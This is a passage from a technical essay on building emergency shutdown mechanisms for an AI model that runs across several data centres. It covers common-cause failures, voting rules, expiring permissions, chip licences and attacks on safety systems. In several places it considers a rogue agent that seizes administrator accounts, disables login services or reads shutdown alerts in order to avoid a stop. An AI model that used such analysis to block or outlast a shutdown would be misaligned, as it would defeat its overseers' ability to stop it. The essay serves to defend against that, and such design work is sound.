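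Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30. At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had received the change and some of the new files were good. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, went down too by coincidence.

The fault also locked people out of the tools for responding to it. The login page for Cloudflare's customer dashboard relied on the company's own bot check, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, adds that security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. The company promised to remove such circular dependencies. The invented operator should check whether anyone could still order a stop if the service being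 stopped had already failed.

#### Shared staff, suppliers and owners

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, should have sealed the well. It had two control units, the blue and yellow pods, and either one should have been able to close the blades automatically if the rig lost contact with it.

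Both pods had hidden faults. The blue pod's main battery was too weak, and someone had wired one of the two coils in a yellow pod valve backwards, so the coils worked against each other. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the yellow pod probably worked that night only because another weak battery had disabled one of the coils. Even so, the blades did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had bent partly out of their path.

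The two pods had different faults, so a search for identical defects would not have linked them. The pods shared maintenance and testing arrangements, which had failed to reveal either fault. They also controlled the same blades, so a second pod could not help if the blades failed.

The operator could have different teams maintain different trigger sites, using procedures they wrote separately. An outside company could run one of the sites, which would also help if the operator's staff were on strike or its accounts were frozen. But the operator would have to trust that company with a vote, and more organisations would have to work together in an emergency.

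### Would different designs fail separately?

If one defect can disable identical devices, using different designs should help. Engineers call this diversity, and they disagree about how much it helps.

In software, the best-known form is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The method assumes that programs developed independently will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program. Each version went through a million automated tests. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, notes that many versions failed in the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they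 used.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that their own experiments had not found the same result and that better development practices could make failures independent. Knight and Leveson replied that these claims needed evidence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a later experiment, explains that hardware is different because physical parts wear out separately, whereas design mistakes need not be independent.

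The experiment counts against multiplying the failure rates of two programs, but diversity can still help. Suppose that two programs each fail 1% of the time and that a tenth of those failures coincide. Both then fail together once in 1,000 uses, which is ten times as often as independent programs would, but a tenth as often as two identical copies that always fail on the same input. Cloudflare's outage shows a partial benefit. The company was running an old and a new version of its traffic software, and the bad file affected both. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept passing traffic but treated every visitor as a likely bot.

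Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. But versions written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes. It would also be unwise to let a model write the software that the operator may need to shut it down.

Besides the work of writing the programs, diversity can make maintenance harder. Hauge and colleagues point out that when a plant has more kinds of device, technicians may go longer without working on any one of them, so they become less familiar with it and may make more mistakes. They consider diversity important for measuring liquid levels in changing conditions, where a single method can be unreliable, but of limited value for valves and pressure gauges.

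For the six data centres, the best place for diversity is between the two actuators at each site. If a bug disabled the job-ending program at every site, the operator could still open the breakers. If this diversity cut the actuators' beta from 5% to 1%, the incomplete shutdowns they cause would fall from 3.5 to 1.2 per 1,000. Using a different program at each data centre would be a poor choice, because a shutdown is complete only if all six stop, and staff would have to learn, test and repair six programs.

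Under a 2-out-of-5 rule, the triggers need only two designs, one at three sites and the other at two. If a defect disabled the more common design, the two remaining triggers could still order a stop. Under a 3-out-of-5 rule they could not, and the operator would need a third design to survive such a defect. This is another advantage of requiring only two votes.

### Releasing updates slowly and stopping everywhere at once

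The November outage and another in December both followed an instant worldwide change, and Cloudflare then decided to release settings the way it already released software. An update goes first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers. The system reverses it automatically if errors increase. Cloudflare wrote that being able to change settings almost instantly across its network is useful but "rarely necessary".

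A shutdown order is one of the rare cases where an instruction must reach all the data centres at once. If it reached them one at a time, failover would move the work to those still running. The operator therefore seems to need a slow system for safety and a fast one for emergencies.

It can have both by separating the order from everything that changes. Trigger software, actuator programs and their settings should go to one site at a time. The order itself should be a short message in a fixed format that contains no new code or settings and that every actuator has already accepted in a trial. Actuators should also check its length and format, so that a malformed message can't crash them the way Cloudflare's oversized file crashed its machines. Cloudflare plans a similar division, slowing down its releases while adding more global kill switches, which turn off a faulty feature everywhere.

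Staged release works less well for shutdown software than for a website, because a broken stop program shows no symptoms until someone uses it, whereas a bad website update soon produces error messages. The operator would therefore have to test a stop at each data centre before updating the next. At one day per site, an update would take about a week. Old and new versions would be in use together during that time, so both must accept the same stop order.

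An urgent security fix may not be able to wait a week. The operator could shorten the interval to an hour, but it should still test the stop at the first data centre before continuing. Staging also can't protect against a false order, which would reach every data centre as quickly as a genuine one. The voting rule has to protect against false orders.

### Counting the independent sites

A plan can have five independent sites against one kind of failure and only one against another. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend finding groups of components with a shared weakness, identifying the root causes and coupling factors, and then assessing the defences. The operator can adapt this into six steps:

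1. For each trigger and actuator, list everything it needs to work, including its building, power, cables, login service, software, settings, staff, suppliers and owner.
2. Trace each item back at least one more step, for example from the network carrier to the trench that its cable runs through.
3. For each item, mark every site that depends on it.
4. Imagine losing one item at a time, and count the remaining votes and the data centres that could still stop.
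5. Repeat the exercise for false stops, looking for any single fault that could produce two votes.
6. Put the known shared items into the calculation separately, and use beta for the causes that nobody has thought of.

Suppose that the operator does this for its five trigger sites under a 2-out-of-5 rule and finds the following:

| What fails | Triggers lost | Triggers left | Is a full stop still possible? |
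|---|---|---|---|
| Any one building | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| All communications on continent A | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| A network carrier that serves continents A and B | 4 | 1 | No |
| The shared login service | 5 | 0 | No |
| The trigger software, through a bad update | 5 | 0 | No |

The operator has five independent sites against a building fire, three against the loss of a continent, two against a carrier's failure, and one against a failure of the login service or the software. A sixth site with the same login and software would not change the last number. The operator would do better to spend the money on local credentials, a second trigger design, and a second carrier for at least one site on continent A or B.

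The answers in the table also depend on the emergency. An agent that has taken over administrator accounts may disable the login service during the incident that requires a stop, so the service's usual reliability would be a poor guide. For any shared item that an agent could reach, the operator should assume it will fail and check whether the remaining triggers and actuators are enough.

The operator should recount the independent sites whenever a supplier, software version or staffing arrangement changes. For example, two network carriers might merge and move their traffic onto one cable. The operator would then have fewer independent sites, even though nothing at the sites had changed.

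## Choosing between a stop command and a permission that expires

Five working trigger sites can't stop a data centre if their messages can't reach it. A network partition is a break in communication that leaves some sites unable to reach others. A damaged cable, a wrong router setting or an attack can cause one, and the machines on both sides usually keep running. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand what an isolated data centre should do.

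It can build the shutdown around a stop command, a message that must arrive for the system to stop. Or it can use an expiring permission, an authorisation to run that lapses unless somebody renews it, so that silence causes a stop. During a partition, the two designs fail in opposite ways:

| Design | If nobody wants a stop | If the operator wants a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The site runs on, as it should | The site runs on: a missed stop |
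| Expiring permission | The site stops: a false stop | The site stops once the permission runs out |

Nothing inside the data centre reveals which column applies, because in both cases no messages arrive.

### The two generals

Acknowledgements can't give certainty, as a well-known thought experiment shows. Two armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy city. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger on the way.

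1. The first general sends the message "attack at nine". He doesn't know whether it arrived, so he can't safely attack.
2. The second general receives it and sends a confirmation. He doesn't know whether that arrived, and without it the first general may stay in camp.
3. The first general confirms the confirmation, and now has the same doubt about his latest messenger.

Adding more rounds doesn't help. Suppose some exchange did make both generals certain, and take the shortest one that works. The sender of its last message never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. Since the exchange always works, the other general must also attack either way. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and still have an exchange that works, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. They can't manage with no messages at all either, because they would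 have no way to agree on a time. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument in 1975, with gangsters in place of generals.

The operator's problem is easier in one respect. A data centre does not need to know that the others will stop too, so it can stop as soon as it receives a valid order. The repeated attempts in the time budget also help against random losses. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, all ten fail only once in 10 billion orders. A cut cable, however, blocks all ten. When no acknowledgement comes back, the sender cannot tell whether the order never arrived or the site stopped and its acknowledgement got lost.

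A permission that expires lets an operator conclude that a data centre has stopped even when no messages can pass between them. If the data centre stops an hour after its last renewal, the operator can withhold the next renewal, wait an hour plus a small margin, and conclude that the site has stopped. Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease, and Cary Gray and David Cheriton described it in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent. The conclusion depends on the data centre's clock and actuators working correctly, so the operator should still confirm the stop when it can.

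### How long a permission should last

The longest time that an isolated site can run after the operator stops renewing is:

worst-case stopping time = L + ε + S

L is the length of the permission, ε is the clock error, and S is the time to shut down. The hypothetical operator allows two minutes to end the jobs, so the total is about 17 minutes for a 15-minute permission and about 62 minutes for a 60-minute one.

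The clock error is small if the data centre measures elapsed time. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 50 parts per million drifts by less than a fifth of a second in an hour. The error can be much larger if the permission expires at a set time of day, because anyone who sets the clock back by three hours extends the permission by three hours. A safer method is for the data centre to send a request containing a new random number and start its countdown when it sends the request, so that a delayed reply can't extend the permission. The reply must include the same number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.

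Shorter permissions stop the site sooner but cause more false stops:

false stops a year = outages a year × chance that an outage outlasts the remaining permission

Suppose the data centre renews its permission every 5 minutes and its link to the issuing site fails 4 times a year. Suppose also that the outages average 10 minutes and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and the chance of lasting longer than t minutes is e^(−t/10). An outage that starts just before a renewal is due finds the permission already 5 minutes old, so L − 5 minutes remain. The rate is then 4 × e^(−(L − 5)/10):

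| Permission | Worst-case stopping time | False stops a year at one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.4 |
| 15 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.3 |
| 60 minutes | 62 minutes | 0.02 |

These figures are slightly high because most outages start partway between renewals. Averaging over the starting time lowers the 15-minute figure from 1.5 to about 1.2. Every extra 23 minutes that a permission lasts cuts false stops by a factor of ten.

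The exponential assumption matters more. It makes very long outages extremely rare, but a ship may need days or weeks to repair a seabed cable. If one outage in twenty lasts a full day, those alone cause 0.2 false stops a year under either a 15-minute or a 60-minute permission. The total for the 60-minute permission then rises from 0.02 to about 0.22. The operator should work from its own outage records and pay most attention to the longest outages.

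To choose between 15 and 60 minutes, the operator can compare the harm from false stops with the harm from late ones. Suppose it orders one genuine stop a year and one emergency in ten isolates a given data centre. A 15-minute permission would then prevent up to 45 minutes of unwanted running once in ten years, or 4.5 minutes a year on average, but would cause about 1.5 extra false stops a year. That is worthwhile only if a false stop at one data centre does less harm than about three minutes of a dangerous model running there. Against agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which took hours to gain control, 60 minutes looks like the better choice.

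### Several issuing sites

If only one site issues permissions, a failure there would make the permissions of all six data centres lapse together, leaving none to take over the customers. More issuing sites make this less likely. If either of two sites can renew a 15-minute permission, and their links fail independently, a given data centre will have a false stop about once in 12,000 years. As with the triggers, shared causes make false stops more frequent. If 5% of outages affect both links, those outages alone cause a false stop about once in 14 years, which is still one-twentieth of the rate with a single issuing site.

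Letting any of five sites renew the permission makes a shutdown harder, because the permission lapses only when all five stop renewing. If each site independently has a 1% chance of renewing by mistake, at least one will do so in 4.9% of shutdowns. A network partition increases the risk, because a site that issues renewals may still reach a data centre after losing contact with everyone who decided to shut that data centre down.

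The operator can fix this by requiring several sites to renew. The table shows the choices for five issuing sites:

| Renewals needed | Sites that must stop renewing to cause a stop | Unreachable sites that the service can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring four renewals matches the 2-out-of-5 rule for stop commands, since two sites can cause a stop under either. But continents A and B each have two of the five sites, so losing either continent would stop the service everywhere. Requiring three renewals is better because the service survives the loss of one continent. At most one side of a partition can keep renewing, since two separate groups can't both contain three of the five sites.

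If the operator prefers to let one site renew permissions alone, it can give the issuing sites expiring permissions too. An issuing site that receives no message from the others for 15 minutes would then stop renewing. The two periods add up, so a data centre with a 15-minute permission could run for 15 + 15 + 2 = 32 minutes after the decision.

Renewal also has to depend on something that staff can withdraw. A program that renews the permission every five minutes without human confirmation will keep a model running even after attackers lock staff out of their accounts. One precaution is for a duty officer at each site to confirm once per shift that the program may continue. If staff lost control and nobody confirmed, renewals would end within about eight hours.

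### Cranes, web certificates and WannaCry

Wireless machine controls already use a permission that expires. The EU's Machinery Directive requires wirelessly controlled machines to stop automatically when they do not receive correct signals, including when communication is lost. A radio-controlled crane typically stops after half a second to two seconds without a valid signal. A permission this short is reasonable because the transmitter is nearby and the worker can restart the crane quickly. With the same limit on links between continents, a network fault lasting only a couple of seconds would cause a shutdown.

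The web has tried both designs on a far larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If somebody steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, which amounts to a stop command. For years, browsers commonly checked for revocation by asking the issuer's server. If the server didn't answer, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise an outage at an issuer would have made many honest sites unreachable. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic and use a stolen key can usually block the check too.

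Partly for this reason, the industry has shortened the certificates. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted for this schedule:

| Issued from | Longest lifetime of a new certificate |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its service for answering revocation queries in August 2025 and now also offers certificates that last about six days. The forum's rules let issuers omit revocation information from certificates that last a week or less. Revocation has improved, since Firefox now downloads a compressed list of revoked certificates in advance instead of relying on an answer when someone visits a site. The trend is still towards relying on expiry,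 but a 47-day certificate would be far too slow for an emergency stop.

A permission that expires can also cause a failure if nobody remembers to renew it. On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain, most of them O2 customers, even though every link was working. The invented operator should therefore raise an urgent alarm if a renewal fails, long before the permission runs out.

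WannaCry, a malicious program, had a stop that worked only while a signal stayed reachable. In May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address. He registered it, which stopped most new infections. He suspected that the criminals had included the check to detect whether researchers were studying the program in a test environment.

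WannaCry ran unless it got an answer from its kill-switch web address. Defenders therefore had to keep the address online, while attackers tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic from hijacked devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations not to block the address as malicious, because doing so could disable the switch on their own networks. Computers that reached the web only through a company proxy server could not get the answer either. New versions without a working check soon appeared. An operator that relies on stop commands must likewise keep every path open, against an opponent that may want to close them.

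### Licences for AI chips

An operator that controls its data centres can choose either a stop command or a permission that expires, but a government that wants to stop chips in somebody else's building has less choice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a permission that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop signal.

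*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic idea, known as offline licensing. A licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. The chip does not need a permanent connection, because it can check a licence locally and receive the next one whenever a link or a physical delivery is available (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

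#### A version in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the serial number so the licence can't be reused, and counts down the cycles as it runs. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip.

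This design has two weaknesses if the aim is a quick stop. First, owners could stockpile licences, and L in the worst-case formula would then be the total of all the licences they had saved. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that the chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. Second, the chip could record used licences securely by writing to tiny fuses that can't be reset, but Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds of spare bits may be available. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits over a five-year life allow one licence about every 18 days, so an isolated chip could run for 18 days after the regulator stopped renewing.

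Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggest Nvidia's H100 chip has the necessary security features. But firmware gives an attacker a few central points to break, and the scheme remains open to physical attacks without hardware changes.

#### Embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block follows four rules:

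1. Its allowance is zero when the chip is switched on.
2. A valid licence adds a fixed amount.
3. Each authorised operation subtracts one.
4. At zero, the block halts the operation that it controls.

To get a licence, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner normally passes to the authorising body. The body signs the number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. The block holds no secret that an attacker could extract, and a copied licence is useless because the next request contains a different number. The authorising body still has to space out its approvals, because the four rules don't prevent an allowance from building up.

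A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas in most security systems an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

The voting problem also arises within a single chip. Having many blocks changes the risks of both theft and false stops compared with a single switch, because the chip's results may be wrong if even one block halts by mistake. Suppose each block has a one in a million chance per year of wrongly rejecting valid licences. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of chips would fail this way each year, or 1,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to limit the risk.

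Petrie handles network failures by making licences last long enough, for instance days, to restore communication by satellite or even deliver the licences on a storage device. Isolated chips would then also keep running for days after a decision to stop. Losing the signing keys would be worse than a network failure, because the chips could never run again. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Deciding who should hold the keys is a matter of protecting against misuse.

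#### Flexible guarantees

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could enforce a licence and finer rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that it could block the chip unless the owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. Authorities could shorten the interval in a crisis, but a chip that was already isolated would not receive the change and could run until its old deadline.

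When a licence expires, the chip need not stop completely. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline set of rules that would always allow small clusters and approved tasks, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. This reduces the harm of a false stop and limits the power of whoever issues the licences. However, nobody could reliably force an update to the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open permanently. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favours slowing a chip over stopping it, because a full stop disrupts other work on the same system. But a slowed chip may still be enough to run an agent that needs little computing power.

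### What exists and what is only designed

The components of these systems are more developed than the complete systems. The H100 already has secure boot and counters that record its operations. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the counters the weakest basis for a licensing system, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist owners who want to cheat. His review of 20 mechanisms places on-chip metering among those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Barnett and colleagues likewise gave hardware-enabled limits on chip use their lowest grade for readiness.

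The embedded blocks and the flexHEG require changes to future chips or their enclosures. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Older chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime.

So far, companies have deployed tracking. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. This would help an authority find chips but not stop them.

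US legislation is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders approved attaching the Act to the annual defence bill in early December, but that Congress had not yet passed the bill. Neither report mentions a licence that expires.

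The hypothetical operator can enforce an expiring permission without waiting for new chips by connecting a small timer, known as a watchdog timer, to the breaker between the backup power and the servers. Each renewal from the operator resets the timer. If none arrives before the permission expires, a program ends the jobs, and then the timer opens the breaker. The timer should be separate from the servers so that an agent with administrator access to them can't reset it or change its clock.

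### Using a command and a permission together

The operator should use both, because a stop command is fast but needs a working network, and an expiring permission limits how long a data centre can keep running if the command doesn't arrive. Any two of the five trigger sites can order a stop, which reaches connected data centres within seconds. Their decision also requires all the issuing sites to stop renewing permissions, so a data centre that never receives the order stops when its current permission expires.

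The permission can expire in two steps. After 15 minutes without a renewal, the data centre freezes, which means it accepts no new agent tasks and starts no new copies of the model, but finishes existing work and still answers ordinary requests. After 60 minutes, it stops completely. Even with a single issuing site, the earlier figures give about nine false freezes a year across the six data centres and one false stop at one of them every ten years.

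| Situation | What stops the data centre | Time from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | The command | About 2 minutes |
| The link is down | The expiring permission | At most about 62 minutes |
| The link is down and the program that ends jobs has failed | The timer and the breaker | About 62 minutes |

The backstop adds to the earlier time budget only when the stop command fails. The whole process, from detection to confirmation, could then take 127 minutes instead of 67. An operator that can't accept this delay has to shorten the permission and tolerate more false stops.

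The service can withstand a broken link more easily than a fault in the issuing software, which can make all six permissions expire together. If such a fault lasted three hours, as Cloudflare's outage did, 60-minute permissions would expire and the whole service would stop. Staged updates reduce this risk, as they do for the trigger software, but a permission long enough to cover every possible repair would effectively have no time limit.

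Customers suffer most of the harm from such a lapse. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model. With an expiring permission, a hospital could also lose the model because a cable to another continent has failed, even though its connection to a nearby data centre still works.

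The operator can reduce this harm by keeping a simpler, less capable model available at each site, under a separate and longer permission, for customers who can't do without a service. A stop command arrives without notice, but a permission's expiry time is known in advance, so a data centre can also alert critical customers as soon as it misses several renewals. With a 60-minute permission, they might have half an hour or more to switch to a substitute. An agent that can read the alert gets the same notice, which is a reason to freeze new tasks before sending the alert.

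## Protecting the switches from people who would misuse or block them

A blackmailer or a hostile government may want to trigger a false stop, which takes the model away from everyone who relies on it, while someone misusing the model may want to prevent a real stop. The earlier figures for missed and false stops cover only accidents. The risk from attacks is harder to calculate, because attackers choose their moment and can try at the second site whatever worked at the first.

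### What an extra site does for an attacker

Suppose each of the operator's five trigger sites has a 2% chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, independently of the others. If any one site can trigger a stop, the chance that an attacker could trigger one that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If a stop requires three sites, the chance falls to about 0.008%, by the binomial formula used earlier.

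To prevent a stop, the attacker has to silence N − M + 1 sites, so that fewer than M remain.

| Rule | Sites needed to force a stop | Chance per year | Sites needed to block a stop | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 1-out-of-5 | 1 | 9.6% | 5 | 3 in a billion |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2 | 0.12% | 2 | 0.12% |
| 2-out-of-4 | 2 | 0.23% | 3 | 0.003% |
| 2-out-of-5 | 2 | 0.38% | 4 | 0.00008% |
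| 3-out-of-5 | 3 | 0.008% | 3 | 0.008% |
| 5-out-of-5 | 5 | 3 in a billion | 1 | 9.6% |

If the rule stays at two votes, each added site makes a forced stop more likely, because an attacker could get a vote from one more place, but it makes a blocked stop much less likely. Going from 2-out-of-3 to 3-out-of-5, which adds two sites and one required vote, reduces both risks.

Under the operator's 2-out-of-5 rule, the chance of an attacker forcing a stop is 0.38% each year, or about one in 260 years. That is several times the rate of accidental false stops, and requiring a third vote would make it about 50 times lower. But a third vote would also make stops easier to block, and silencing a site is usually easier than taking it over, since an attacker may only have to cut its cables or lock its staff out. If each site has a 10% chance of being silenced this way, an attacker could block a 3-out-of-5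 rule 0.86% of the time and a 2-out-of-5 rule only 0.046% of the time. Even if only one blocking attack in a hundred coincided with a real emergency, two votes would be the better rule as long as a missed stop did more than about 46 times as much harm as a false one.

A freeze needs only one vote, so any of the 11 triggers can impose it. If an attacker has a 2% chance per year of gaining control of each trigger, the chance of controlling at least one is 20% per year. A single freeze does little harm, but staff who see one every night may start to ignore freezes or disconnect the trigger. The operator could let a freeze lapse after an hour unless a second site confirms it, which is still longer than the 30 minutes allowed for a decision.

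All these figures assume that breaking into one site doesn't help an attacker break into the next. If the five sites run the same software, it probably does. Suppose an attacker who controls one site has a 50% chance of breaking into each of the other four. The chance of getting at least two more is 11/16, or 69%. Multiplying that by the 9.6% yearly chance of a first break-in puts the risk of a forced stop under 3-out-of-5 at 6.6% a year, about 850 times the 0.008% in the table. Even the milder assumption used for accidents, that 5% of failures hit every site, gives 0.1%.

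### Stop signals that anyone can send

Over a weekend in August 2023, somebody broadcast the emergency radio signal that makes Polish trains brake. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that the false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions. Police made several arrests, and one of the men charged was a policeman, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

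An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* says the railway records several hundred such signals a year. He adds that the signal can't derail a train or change its route, because it only applies the emergency brakes of trains within range. This design limits the damage from misuse, and people who see danger on the track don't need a password to send the signal. A railway can tolerate false stops because its trains can soon set off again. An AI service on three continents could not tolerate several hundred of them a year, so its actuators have to check who sent each order.

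*End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, first published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in July 2025, warns that the radio link between the front and rear of many American trains does not properly verify who is sending a brake command. The same weakness could let an attacker stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no case in which anyone had used it, and said that an attacker could not exploit it remotely.

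The weakness is in the industry's shared protocol, so a railway can't avoid it by buying from another manufacturer. CISA lists affected devices from three companies. One of them, Siemens, says no software fix is planned, and the industry is working on new equipment instead. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. The invented operator should build sender checks into its actuators from the start, because adding them later could mean replacing equipment in buildings that other companies own.

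### Attacks on the safety equipment itself

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which shut the plant down when a reading becomes dangerous. US prosecutors charged a Russian government researcher over the attack in an indictment made public in 2022. They say the attackers designed their software to disable the safety system while it still appeared to work normally. Instead, the software caused faults that made the controllers shut the plant down twice.

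The attackers seem to have been trying to cause a missed stop, but they caused two false stops instead. The security company FireEye reported in an early account that a failed check between a controller's redundant processors triggered a shutdown. Redundancy helped because it exposed the tampering, but it might not have helped if the attackers had changed every processor in the same way without an error. The false stops were the only warning the plant had, which is a good reason to investigate every false stop before restarting.

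On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, says the attackers damaged equipment at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. The grid company could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attack.

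For the six data centres, the equivalent would be a model that keeps serving customers after the operator has lost the power to stop it. The loss might go unnoticed until the operator needed to stop the model. An expiring permission would stop the model within about an hour, but it isn't suitable everywhere. The attack on the farms came during snowstorms and low temperatures. If the farms had been designed to shut down when they lost contact, the attackers would have cut off their electricity when people needed it most.

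CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed that, in the same campaign, attackers had shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff responded quickly enough that nobody lost heating. The attack depended partly on a misconfigured private network. CERT Polska surveyed other organisations with similar systems and found that the same mistake was common in Poland, and it believes the same is true abroad. Separate organisations can thus have the same weakness without sharing equipment or staff, so hiring an outside company to run one of the trigger sites does not guarantee that the site is independent.

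Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers to a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as connected to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group. The operator can't count on identifying attackers in time to predict what they will do next, so it should plan for both aims.

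### How many key holders are enough

An actuator can check an order by verifying its digital signature. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If each trigger site holds a private key, designers must decide how many keys there should be and how many must sign an order.

Let f be the number of key holders who may be corrupt, whether because somebody has bribed or threatened them or because an attacker controls their equipment. The rule has to meet two conditions:

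1. The corrupt holders must not be able to produce an order by themselves. The number of signatures required, M, must therefore be at least f + 1.
2. The honest holders must be able to produce an order if every corrupt holder refuses to sign. There are N − f honest holders, so N − f must be at least M.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives N ≥ M + f ≥ 2f + 1. To withstand one corrupt holder, the operator needs at least three holders and two signatures. To withstand two, it needs at least five holders and three signatures, and to withstand three, at least seven holders and four signatures.

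To withstand f corrupt holders, the operator needs at least 2f + 1 holders in total if every honest one answers. If up to c honest holders may be asleep or cut off, it needs 2f + 1 + c. The operator's 2-out-of-5 rule can therefore withstand one corrupt site while two honest ones don't answer. It fails with two corrupt sites, because those two can order a stop on their own.

Computer scientists often use a stricter requirement, 3f + 1, for systems whose members must agree on what happened and in what order. The triggers don't have to agree on this, because each data centre counts valid signatures and shuts down when it has enough, even if the other data centres have not yet received them.

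The number f should include every site that an attacker could take over through a single weakness. The two trigger designs suggested earlier for a 2-out-of-5 rule are enough to protect against an accidental defect but not against an attacker, who could exploit a weakness in either design to gain at least the two votes the rule requires.

A third design solves this. Suppose two sites use design A, two use design B and one uses design C, and an order needs two votes from sites with different designs. An attacker who exploits a weakness in one design can't force a stop, because all their votes come from that design. They can't block one either, because sites using the other two designs can still vote. If each site is silent 10% of the time, the chance of a missed stop is about 0.2%, compared with 0.046% for an ordinary 2-out-of-5 rule and 0.86% for 3-out-of-5. The operator would have to maintain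 three designs, but the different-designs rule is probably the best of the three for a system that skilled attackers are likely to target.

### Threshold signatures

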